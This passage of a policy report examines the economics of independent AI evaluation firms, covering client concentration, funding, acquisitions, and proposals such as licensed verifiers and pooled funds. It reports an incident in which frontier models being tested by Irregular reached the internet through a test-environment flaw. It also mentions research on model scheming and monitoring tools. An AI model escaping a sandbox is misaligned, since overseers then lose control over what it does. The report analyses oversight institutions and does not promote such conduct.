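The cases are also not a fair sample. Under contracts like the ones OpenAI excerpted in 2025, evaluators needed the company's approval to publish, so criticism based on privileged access reached the public only if OpenAI had approved its publication. METR and Apollo are unusually well known, so a developer that dropped either would face questions from journalists and perhaps from Congress, whereas a small firm might not hear from its client again. Neither side would have much reason to announce that the relationship had ended, and the firm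 might be unable to tell whether its last report was the cause.

There is better evidence that evaluators adjust their reports in advance. METR attributed several editorial choices in its Frontier Risk Report to its need for good relations with the developers. METR disclosed those choices, and they may have been sound, but they show that an unpaid evaluator took its future access into account when deciding what to publish, without any developer having to threaten it.

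A developer could retaliate against an evaluator by quietly narrowing its access, which would be easier to detect if evaluators recorded the access they requested. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will publish its requests for further access and whether OpenAI granted them. If Transluce's first report is harsh, outsiders can compare that record with the terms OpenAI offers for the follow-up in 2027.

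## Whether small evaluation firms can survive on a few customers

Customer concentration risk is the danger that a firm that earns much of its income from a few customers will fail if it loses one or two of them. An evaluator that loses a developer's business must still pay its staff. New companies can also fail because the product doesn't work, the founders fall out, or the money runs out before the first sale. An evaluator that avoids all of these problems can still close because one developer cut its budget.

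The risk of failing after losing a customer is separate from the pressure to please customers. A firm can lose a client to a budget cut even if its evaluations are lenient, and if it has savings or other work, it can be strict and survive losing a client.

### Clients that leave separately or together

Take a firm that fails if it loses at least half its revenue in a year. Its clients all pay the same, and each has a 20% chance of leaving during the year, regardless of what the others do. (These figures are invented.) With two clients, losing either is fatal. The firm survives only if both stay, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so its chance of failure is 36%. With ten clients, it fails only if five or more leave. The chance that exactly k of n clients leave is

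C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k clients. Adding up the results for five to ten departures gives about 3%.

The gap widens over time. If both firms start every year with a full list of clients, the firm with two has an 11% chance of lasting five years, and the firm with ten has an 85% chance.

Frontier developers may stop buying at around the same time, though, because they have similar investors and face the same political pressures. If one developer's staff learn to run a specialist firm's test cheaply, the others will probably learn soon afterwards. Outside testing is also mostly voluntary, so a developer that pays for it partly because its rivals do may stop when they stop.

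Suppose that in one year out of ten, all clients leave at once because they cut their budgets or bring testing in-house. In each of the other nine years, each client has an 11% chance of leaving independently, so its overall chance of leaving in a given year is still about 20%.

| Equal clients | Departures that ruin the firm | Chance of failure if clients leave independently | Chance of failure if they sometimes leave together |
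|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 36% | 29% |
| 4 | 2 | 18% | 16% |
| 6 | 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 10 | 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.3% | 10% |

The shared shock triples the risk for a firm with ten clients, and no number of extra clients will bring it below 10%. It slightly helps a firm with two clients, because departures that would each have been fatal now sometimes happen in the same year. (One client is safer than two in this example only because losing exactly half the revenue is fatal.)

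A firm that can replace clients quickly is much safer. If it has a 75% chance of replacing a lost client before its money runs out, the chance of losing that client's revenue for good falls from 20% to 5%. For a firm that needs two independent clients to survive, the chance of failure then falls from 36% to about 10%. Scarce expertise therefore helps a firm survive as well as keep its fees up, unless every developer stops buying at once.

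Irregular, the Israeli firm that tests models' hacking ability, was involved in incidents that might have driven its clients away all at once. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that, according to Irregular, a single problem in its test environment let models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reach the internet. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. Irregular accepted some of the responsibility, citing its own faulty internet setting and the way its customers had set up their software.

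Irregular's co-founder, Omer Nevo, said that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Nevo had a strong incentive to say so because the company was raising money, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced in August that they were still working with it. A scarce supplier can apparently survive a failure that embarrasses all its main clients. The episode is weaker evidence that it could survive a general budget cut, because the breaches gave developers a reason to want more security testing.

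### Investments that only one client can use

Some of what an evaluator buys or builds for a client is worth much less to anyone else. This specialised investment, as economists call it, includes software that connects a test to one developer's internal systems, security approvals for staff, and knowledge of how that developer trains its models. A general method for detecting deception is less specialised, since every frontier developer could use it.

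Specialised investment weakens a firm when its contract comes up for renewal. Suppose an evaluator spends $100,000 on tools and clearances for one developer, expecting a fee of $200,000 a year for four years. If each year's work costs $150,000, the annual surplus of $50,000 would repay the investment twice over by the end of the fourth year.

After the first year, the developer offers only $160,000. If the tools are worthless elsewhere, the evaluator still does better by accepting, because it earns a surplus of $10,000 instead of nothing. It then earns a total surplus of $80,000 over the four years, less than it spent on the tools. But if it could use the tools for another client and earn a surplus of $30,000 a year, it would refuse any fee below $180,000, and its total surplus would be at least $140,000.

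An evaluator that expects this can ask for a long contract or payment up front. If the developer refuses, the evaluator may build only tests that it can reuse with other customers. The firm would be safer but would test each developer's own systems less thoroughly.

Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) that converting its tests to the software its partners knew best had been "quite painful." After a three-month trial, it replaced the software it had developed over the previous year with AISI's free Inspect software. A shared format makes it easier to offer the same test to several developers, which makes the firm less dependent on each of them.

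Embedded evaluation, by contrast, ties an evaluator more closely to one customer. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, for example, and that approval is no use at Anthropic. Evaluators who spend months inside a company learn its tools and records, but much of what they learn is confidential. The developer's researchers also spend time explaining their systems, and would have to do so again for a replacement. That gives an established evaluator some protection, and may be one reason Irregular's clients stayed.

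### Relying on donors

Nonprofits can avoid depending on developers for income by not charging them. METR has taken this approach furthest, and has raised enough from donors to support a substantial organisation. But a nonprofit with two equal donors, each with a 20% chance of leaving, faces the same risk as the firm with two clients.

Apollo Research also began with donations. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for Apollo's startup costs. A later grant of $2,178,700 was for general support. Apollo was still looking for money in December 2024, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), although it had by then become one of the best-known evaluators.

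Grants can also be slow. Luthien, a small safety nonprofit, decided to become a company in 2026, complaining that "grant cycles move slower than the market we're trying to shape". It was still waiting for the American tax authorities to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts. It also had another reason to convert, because it had joined a start-up programme that accepted only for-profit companies.

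### Selling products to other businesses

Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its owners but commits to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its evaluations and research was growing fast, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y but did not disclose the amount. Donors would continue to fund part of its research and its policy work.

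To protect its mission, Apollo reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three members at the time, and only one of the two seats existed, so the other two members could outvote the independent director.

Apollo also set up a separate team to make monitoring products, beginning with tools for watching AI agents that write software, and now offers a product called Watcher. If Watcher finds customers across the economy, Apollo will depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic. But Apollo planned to start with companies at the forefront of developing or using agents. Some of these may be developers it evaluates, and selling them a second product would not reduce that dependence much.

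Such sales could also create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that sold its monitoring software to a developer might have to judge whether that developer's monitoring worked. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research refuses work whose payment depends on the result, generally asks for a fair market fee, and turns down other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. The published rules don't mention product sales.

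Apollo Research still evaluates models, but according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations had become its "second priority", behind research into whether and how future models will scheme. Apollo argued that tests of today's models cannot predict how the next generation will behave. This is a good scientific reason for the change, and the firm was still hiring evaluators, so there is no clear sign that its product business displaced evaluations. However, the two now compete for investment and managers' attention.

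Gray Swan has a similar mix of customers. It red-teams frontier models and sells security tools to businesses that use AI. Its two lines of work share more skills than Apollo's do. A method for tricking a frontier model often works on a bank's chatbot too, so work for one kind of customer can improve what the firm sells to the other.

Evaluation firms that seek ordinary business customers will face well-funded competitors. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reports that HiddenLayer plans to spend part of its new funding on securing AI coding agents, the area where Apollo began. Alice, which sells safety and security services for AI systems, has raised $280 million in total, half of it in its latest round, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*. An evaluator that enters this market depends less on a few customers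 but takes on the ordinary risks of a start-up.

### Raising venture capital

Irregular started in 2023 as Pattern Labs. In September 2025 it announced an $80 million round, led by the venture funds Sequoia and Redpoint, that reportedly valued it at $450 million. A year later it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), although the round was not yet final. Nevo put its staff at 50, so the $1.5 billion valuation would come to $30 million per employee.

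Venture capital gives a firm time to replace a lost client. If each of Irregular's 50 employees cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), $80 million in venture capital would pay them for just over three years without revenue. The firm would also be under less pressure to give in if a developer threatened to leave.

The investors will eventually want a return, however. Globes gives no revenue figure for Irregular, but if the company were valued at ten times its annual revenue, it would need revenue of $150 million to be worth $1.5 billion. If its only customers were six frontier developers, they would have to pay an average of $25 million a year each. Irregular would probably have to sell them more than evaluations, or find many other customers.

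Irregular has already broadened its work. Nevo said it was improving models' defensive abilities, helping train them to be safer, and working with governments. The broader work could make its tests better, because the people who find a weakness can help fix it. But an evaluator that has helped train a model has a reason to find that the training worked.

### Selling the firm

Faculty was an independent British company when it won its AISI contract in 2024. Accenture has since bought it, and Faculty now leads the embedded evaluations that Anthropic announced in September 2026. The sale greatly enlarged the evaluation work, given the size of Accenture's planned investment, but it also brought conflicts of interest from Accenture's other business.

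Losing Anthropic's business would not bankrupt Accenture, but it could end Accenture's evaluation work, because a large company can close a unit that has lost its main customer.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo had little to do with a shortage of customers. Promptfoo makes software that businesses use to test and attack their own AI applications. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used it, which would be over 125 companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* puts the number at "30-plus". The software is free to download, so many users may have paid nothing, but even the lower figure is several times the number of frontier developers.

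Promptfoo had 23 employees and had raised $23 million. Its last investment round, in July 2025, valued it at $86 million, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents*. OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026 without giving the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether investors made a good profit or sold because the company was in trouble. The deal later closed, and Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI.

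OpenAI (2026) planned to build the automated attacks into its platform for creating AI agents. More businesses may test their agents as a result, but with a test owned by the company that sells them the model. Promptfoo has promised to keep supporting other companies' models, and its licence lets anyone copy and develop the code. These measures help protect against neglect or bias, but they do not replace an independent firm with its own staff and reputation. A bank using Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's now has a reason to check the tool as well.

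When a developer buys an evaluator, it gains skilled staff and its rivals lose an independent supplier. Specialist firms can refuse, as Goodfire reportedly did when OpenAI considered buying it, but a firm about to run out of money may have to sell.

### Whether small firms have failed as predicted

In theory, a small evaluator that depends on fees from two or three developers will often fail. The best-known firms are not a clean test of this because they also had other funding. Apollo had donors and then investors, and Irregular had venture capital, so their survival does not show that frontier evaluation pays for itself. Without revenue figures for each client, outsiders cannot tell whether either firm's fees cover its costs, or how much it would lose if its largest client left.

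The sample of visible firms also favours survivors. Journalists report investment rounds and acquisitions, and developers name evaluators that finished their work. A five-person firm that lost its only contract might take down its website without anyone reporting it.

Looking only at surviving firms can hide how often small evaluators fail. Suppose 20 had opened in 2023, each with two clients and a 36% chance of failing each year. After three years, 0.64³, or 26%, would be left, which is about five firms. Someone who looked only at those five would find no failures, even though 15 had closed.

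A fairer test would start with a list of firms made before anyone knew which would survive. A researcher could take every outside evaluator named in system cards and public contracts from 2023 and 2024, and find out which ones still carry out evaluations. The list would miss evaluators that developers never named. The researcher would also need to record firms that stayed open but moved to other work, such as selling security software, because anyone who wants frontier models tested has lost those firms too.

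### Demand since September 2026

The pledges of September 2026 improved the outlook for specialists, but the new work may not last. When Apollo's four-month pilot ends, OpenAI could extend it or leave Apollo to find other work for six people. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if, among other things, evaluators get too few resources.

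Demand for evaluations can grow without raising revenue for the firms that sell them. METR and Transluce, for instance, are assessing OpenAI without payment. A developer that can get a respected nonprofit's opinion for free has less reason to pay a commercial specialist. Donors who support free evaluations may make it harder for paid evaluators to survive, even though their support makes the work more independent.

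New laws may provide steadier business, but some of it is years away. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, so a small firm hoping to sell them needs other income to pay its staff through 2027. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If it covered six companies, all the licensed evaluators would share 12 assessments a year. A legal duty would at least keep clients from all giving up outside assessments in the same year, which a firm can't protect against by having more clients, but each developer could still change evaluators.

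### Competition from consultancies

Large consultancies can offer evaluations at prices that a specialist cannot match. A consultancy might charge $100,000 for an evaluation that costs it $150,000 if the relationship brought in other work worth more than the loss. A specialist has to cover its costs from evaluation fees. Consultancies also already know the clients. OpenAI, for example, has alliances with Accenture, BCG, Capgemini and McKinsey, according to The Next Web.

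A consultancy's other dealings may disqualify it where a client or regulator insists on independence, which leaves an opening for specialist firms. The size of that opening depends on how strictly developers and lawmakers define independence.

Licensing rules could help or hurt small firms. A licence that costs $200,000 a year would take 10% of the revenue of a firm earning $2 million, but a negligible share of a large consultancy's. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialities. Under such a system, a firm that only tests for deception would not have to prove that it can also audit computer security.

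They also suggest that evaluators fill gaps in their expertise through subcontracts and consortia. A consultancy could then supply project managers and security staff while a specialist designs the tests. Several small evaluators already work together this way on the EU's contract for weapons risks. Subcontracting would give a specialist a way to survive without building a large company, but a specialist that got most of its work from a single consultancy would again depend on one customer.

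## Ways to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator

An outside evaluation involves five decisions: whether to test, who does the testing, what the test covers, who pays, and who sees the result. Under an ordinary contract, the developer makes or shares all five. Under most proposals for reform, developers would keep paying but give up some of the other decisions.

If a buyer is whoever picks the evaluator and agrees on the terms, the proposals also change how many buyers evaluators have. When six developers pay into a fund that hires every evaluator, the fund is the only buyer, even though the money still comes from six companies.

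| Arrangement | Whether to test | Who tests | What it covers | Who pays | Who sees the full result | Number of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | Developer | Developer | Developer, often with the evaluator | Developer or donors | Developer | Few |
| Audit mandate | Lawmakers | Developer | Lawmakers and auditor | Developer | Developer, sometimes officials | The same or slightly more |
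| Compulsory pooled fund | Lawmakers | Fund administrator | Evaluator and overseers | Developers, through fees | Developer and overseers | One |
| Regulator's order | Regulator | Regulator or developer | Regulator | Developer | Regulator and developer | One more, if the regulator does the hiring |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, which passes on the cost | Insurer | As many as there are willing insurers |
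| Customer demand | Customers | Usually the developer | Customers and developer | Developer or customers | Depends on the contract | More, if customers do the hiring |

### Legal audit mandates

Under a law that requires evaluations, developers no longer decide whether to be evaluated, but they still choose their assessors much as before unless the law also covers that choice.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

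The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, followed it, and reported on its new models, but does not have to test any models. The law may also lead to some model tests, because the framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, though the company decides how to use them.

The developer hires the auditor and may pay it. The law forbids tying payment to the result and bars an auditor if either side has a "financial interest" in the other, a term it does not define. Owning shares would presumably count, but Accenture's business of selling services built on Claude might not. The law also has no rule about changing auditors. A developer must retain one every year, so an auditor that wants to keep the work needs the client's goodwill each year.

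A mandate could increase demand for lenient evaluators. While testing is voluntary, developers that dislike scrutiny can avoid it, and those that hire evaluators have some reason to want the results. A mandate makes reluctant developers hire evaluators too, and they will look for the most lenient one the law allows. It also puts evaluators in a stronger position to negotiate fees.

The developer also receives the report first and then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality permits. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

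The maximum penalty for skipping an audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A thorough audit could cost more than the fine, though a company that refused one would also face bad publicity and a lawsuit from the state's attorney general.

The EU's code of practice requires outside evaluations only if the developer can find qualified assessors. Because the developer conducts the search, it also chooses the evaluator.

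### Licensed verifiers

Licensing evaluators narrows a developer's choice without removing it. As LawAI explains, the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs) owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose "regulatory markets" would require developers to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar system of "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than its developers do, that fixed rules cannot keep up with it, and that competition would push private verifiers to set better standards.

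However, verifiers would compete for business from the companies they verify. Fathom welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act as a way to build a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers, but if only a handful of developers have to hire one, each new verifier gives those developers more bargaining power over the others.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill, which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, on terms that match Illinois's almost word for word. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have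 to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The IVO would have much more independence than the auditor. To get a licence, it would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Commerce Department would have to approve. It would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would still choose the IVO, but would lose most of its control over what the assessment covers and its chance to see the report before officials do.

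The bill's main defence against lenient IVOs is the threat to their licences. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The exception is if the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. In the earlier example of an evaluator with six equal clients, honesty cost 3.3% of expected revenue and leniency 3%. If being exposed as lenient, which had a 5% chance, cost the evaluator its licence and all its revenue, leniency would cost 5%, more than honesty. An evaluator with two clients would still be tempted to be lenient, since honesty would cost it 10%.

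The threat works only if the department notices failures. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to establish that office, and points out that the bill would also stop states from passing new laws on third-party auditing, so they could not use such laws to make up for a weak federal office.

LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that SB 813, which set up California's voluntary system for designating IVOs, passed both houses. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, as chapter 179 of that year's statutes, although LawAI wrote that the bill had failed.

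LawAI was describing an early draft, under which a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing it proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption before passage, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

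The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That rule should discourage a developer from rewarding a friendly assessor with an inflated fee. But fees for frontier evaluations are mostly secret, so officials may struggle to determine the market rate. If a few buyers have pushed fees down, the market rate will be too low.

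Connecticut's pilot, also voluntary, is part of Senate Bill 5, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), although Kalkar and colleagues give the bill number as HB 5222. The bill became law as *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The state's consumer protection department will run the pilot to test whether third parties can check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The limit of five approved verifiers restricts the developer's choice and the competition among verifiers. This might help the approved firms resist pressure, but it might equally shut out a small specialist.

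### A compulsory pooled fund

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues published the most detailed plan so far for a compulsory fund, which would work as follows:

1. Lawmakers decide which AI systems need independent evaluation, and require companies to pay in advance.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify, and for what kind of work. An evaluator approved to test AI tutors could not automatically test hacking ability.
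3. A separately governed administrator within that body collects fees on a sliding scale, which takes account of the expected workload and the complexity of the assessment. A publicly accountable authority approves the fees and the budget.
4. The administrator divides the money into five accounts: evaluations; a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents; grants for new methods and new evaluators; public reporting; and administration.
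5. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
6. A committee picks the evaluator. It first rejects inadequate bids and only then compares costs. The company may object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but cannot choose a different one.
7. The evaluator does the work. If the company refuses access to something, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. "Insufficient evidence" is an acceptable finding, so a company cannot pass by withholding information.
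8. The administrator pays at agreed milestones, whatever the result. An evaluator earns nothing extra for finding more failures.
9. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public gets a statement of the scope, result and limitations. The company can correct problems or dispute findings, and a second evaluator, paid from the reserve, reviews technical disputes.

The administrator would not see the findings, which would make it harder to punish an evaluator for them. The oversight body would inspect a mix of randomly chosen, high-stakes and disputed evaluations and tell the administrator how good the evaluators' work was. If a conclusion lacked support, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

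The best evidence for assigning assessors and paying them centrally comes from the Gujarat experiment, but that experiment also relied on repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy. The AI plan has no such bonus, so its success would depend heavily on how often the oversight body inspected evaluators' work and used the reserve to repeat their tests.

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the oversight body, the fund administrator, and the organisations that would certify evaluators and validate their methods either do not exist or have no authority over IVOs.

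### Precedents for the fees

The closest precedent for the levy is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and later amendments require companies and broker-dealers to pay "accounting support fees" towards its budget, and a company that does not pay faces legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the budget.

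But the fees fund the board that oversees auditors, and companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. The board is therefore a better precedent for charging AI developers than for assigning them evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These measures would limit the client-pays model but leave it in place.

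Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. The agency decides whether a drug is safe enough, but it reviews results from trials that the companies themselves organised. The nearest AI equivalent would be a larger CAISI, funded by developers, that checked their internal tests, though this would create little work for private evaluators.

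Illinois already has part of what it would need for a levy. From 2027, each large developer must pay its share of the state agency's costs for administering the Illinois AI law. Developers pay their auditors separately. Legislators could add auditors' fees to this charge and have the agency hire the auditors.

Developers could also set up a pooled fund voluntarily. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, for six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end one without the trustees' consent. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a decision, but the board depends on Meta for further contributions. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord pay on a sliding scale for a joint factory safety programme, but signing is voluntary. A developer that disliked an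 evaluator's findings could leave a fund like that, raising the cost for those that stayed.

### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator can separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator without collecting any money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority may order a financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", an independent expert. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays either way. When the regulator appoints the expert, the firm does not control whether the review happens or who does it.

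The EU's AI Office would benefit from the power to bill developers for evaluations. It can already evaluate models through contractors, but it pays them from a small public budget. If developers paid, the office could order more evaluations and choose the evaluators itself.

The regulator would be spending someone else's money, so it would have little reason to bargain over the fee, and an expert might charge far more than the work cost. Independent approval of the scope and budget would limit overcharging. Kalkar and colleagues recommend such approval for their own version of these reviews.

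Regulators order skilled-person reviews in response to a particular concern, and Kalkar and colleagues note that an AI version would need a clear threshold for ordering a review. If the regulator waits for an incident, the review may come too late to prevent serious harm. A small evaluation firm also could not rely on irregular orders for its income.

### The administrator's buyer power

A compulsory fund would replace the market's few buyers with one. Evaluators would depend less on the companies they assess, but they would rely entirely on the fund's administrator for compulsory work.

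A single buyer does not have to push prices down. The single corporate buyer in the earlier model held back because it could keep the money it saved. An administrator that must spend its budget, and wants as many evaluations as possible, has no such reason to hold back. The size of the levy then determines how much testing takes place. With the same invented supply price of 100 + 10q, in thousands of dollars, the results are:

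| Levy spent on evaluations | Evaluations a year | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,313 | 7.5 | 175 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 200 |
| 6,000 | 20 | 300 |

The smallest levy produces the same outcome as the single corporate buyer, and the middle one matches a competitive market. The largest funds 20 evaluations, the number that was best for society when each had a public benefit of 300. A well-funded administrator could therefore correct both buyer power and the neglect of public benefits. But developers would lobby for a low levy, and an underfunded administrator would pay evaluators no more than a single corporate buyer would.

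The administrator could also underpay on individual jobs, because it would see every bid while each evaluator would know only its own. Comparing prices only among adequate bids gives some protection. Publishing the fee for each job would give more, and would also create the public price record that the field lacks.

Favouritism would do more damage under a single administrator than it does now, because an evaluator that fell out with the administrator would lose all its compulsory work, whereas one that falls out with OpenAI today can still approach Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues would give committee members fixed terms, make them step aside when they have a conflict of interest, and rotate jobs among qualified firms. But there may be only one or two firms qualified to test for scheming, which would leave the committee little choice even if its rules were fair. These specialists could also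 demand high prices, since the administrator would have few or no alternatives.

METR refuses developers' money, so it would have to decide whether that rule covers money that developers must pay by law and that an administrator then distributes.

Politicians, like companies, could capture the administrator. The White House's dealings with CAISI show how quickly an agency's staff and priorities can change. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body need not be part of the government, which could protect it from political shifts and from limits on public salaries. But a body that collects compulsory fees needs legal authority and public oversight, so it could never be fully insulated from politics. Splitting the fund between two independent administrators would give evaluators an alternative, though it would duplicate costs.

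The fund would also depend on a few companies. If four developers paid 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the levy, the fund would lose 40% of its income when the largest contributor went bankrupt or stopped building frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require reserves and to set out what happens if a company becomes insolvent.

### Payment by insurers

Under the compulsory liability insurance that LawAI prefers, the insurer can hire an evaluator, decide what to test, and raise the premium or refuse cover if the developer withholds access. The developer still pays for the evaluation through its premium but has no say in who tests its models.

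A developer could look for the least demanding insurer, just as it might look for the most lenient IVO. But unlike an IVO, an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money when something goes wrong.

This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on evaluation, even if an evaluation would remove the whole risk. Insurers would probably care more about frequent, moderate losses, such as leaked customer data, than about the catastrophic risks that frontier evaluators specialise in.

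Insurance could bring several new buyers into the market, but insurers that shared one large policy might all rely on a single evaluation. An insurer that paid for a good evaluation would also have a reason to keep it from competitors, so the public might learn nothing from it.

Insurers cannot take on this role if their policies exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' pending requests about such exclusions. They also recommend that, when governments buy AI, they require frontier companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. That would create some demand for insurance without a general requirement to buy it.

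### Demand from business customers

Companies that use AI far outnumber those that build frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. They want companies that use AI to factor independent evaluation into their choice of AI products, and eventually to pay into the pooled fund.

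If customers only ask the developer for a certificate, the developer still picks the evaluator and evaluators gain no new buyers. Customers become buyers only if they hire the evaluator themselves, and few would pay for a frontier evaluation alone. If an evaluation costs $1 million and is worth $20,000 to each hospital using the model, any hospital that bought it alone would lose money. Fifty hospitals sharing the cost would break even, and with a thousand the total benefit would be twenty times the cost. But the hospitals would need to organise themselves, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

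Evaluators would also need the developer's cooperation. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside software company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency could not supply it reliably, completely or on time, and later audits suffered. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to share some information with companies that build on them. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to be required to share it with evaluators too.

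Governments have more leverage than most customers because they buy at scale and can write their requirements into contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend making frontier audits a condition of public purchases, with the strictest rules for health and defence. A defence ministry could insist on naming the auditor, but if it only asked for proof of an audit, the developer would still choose the auditor, as under the Illinois law.
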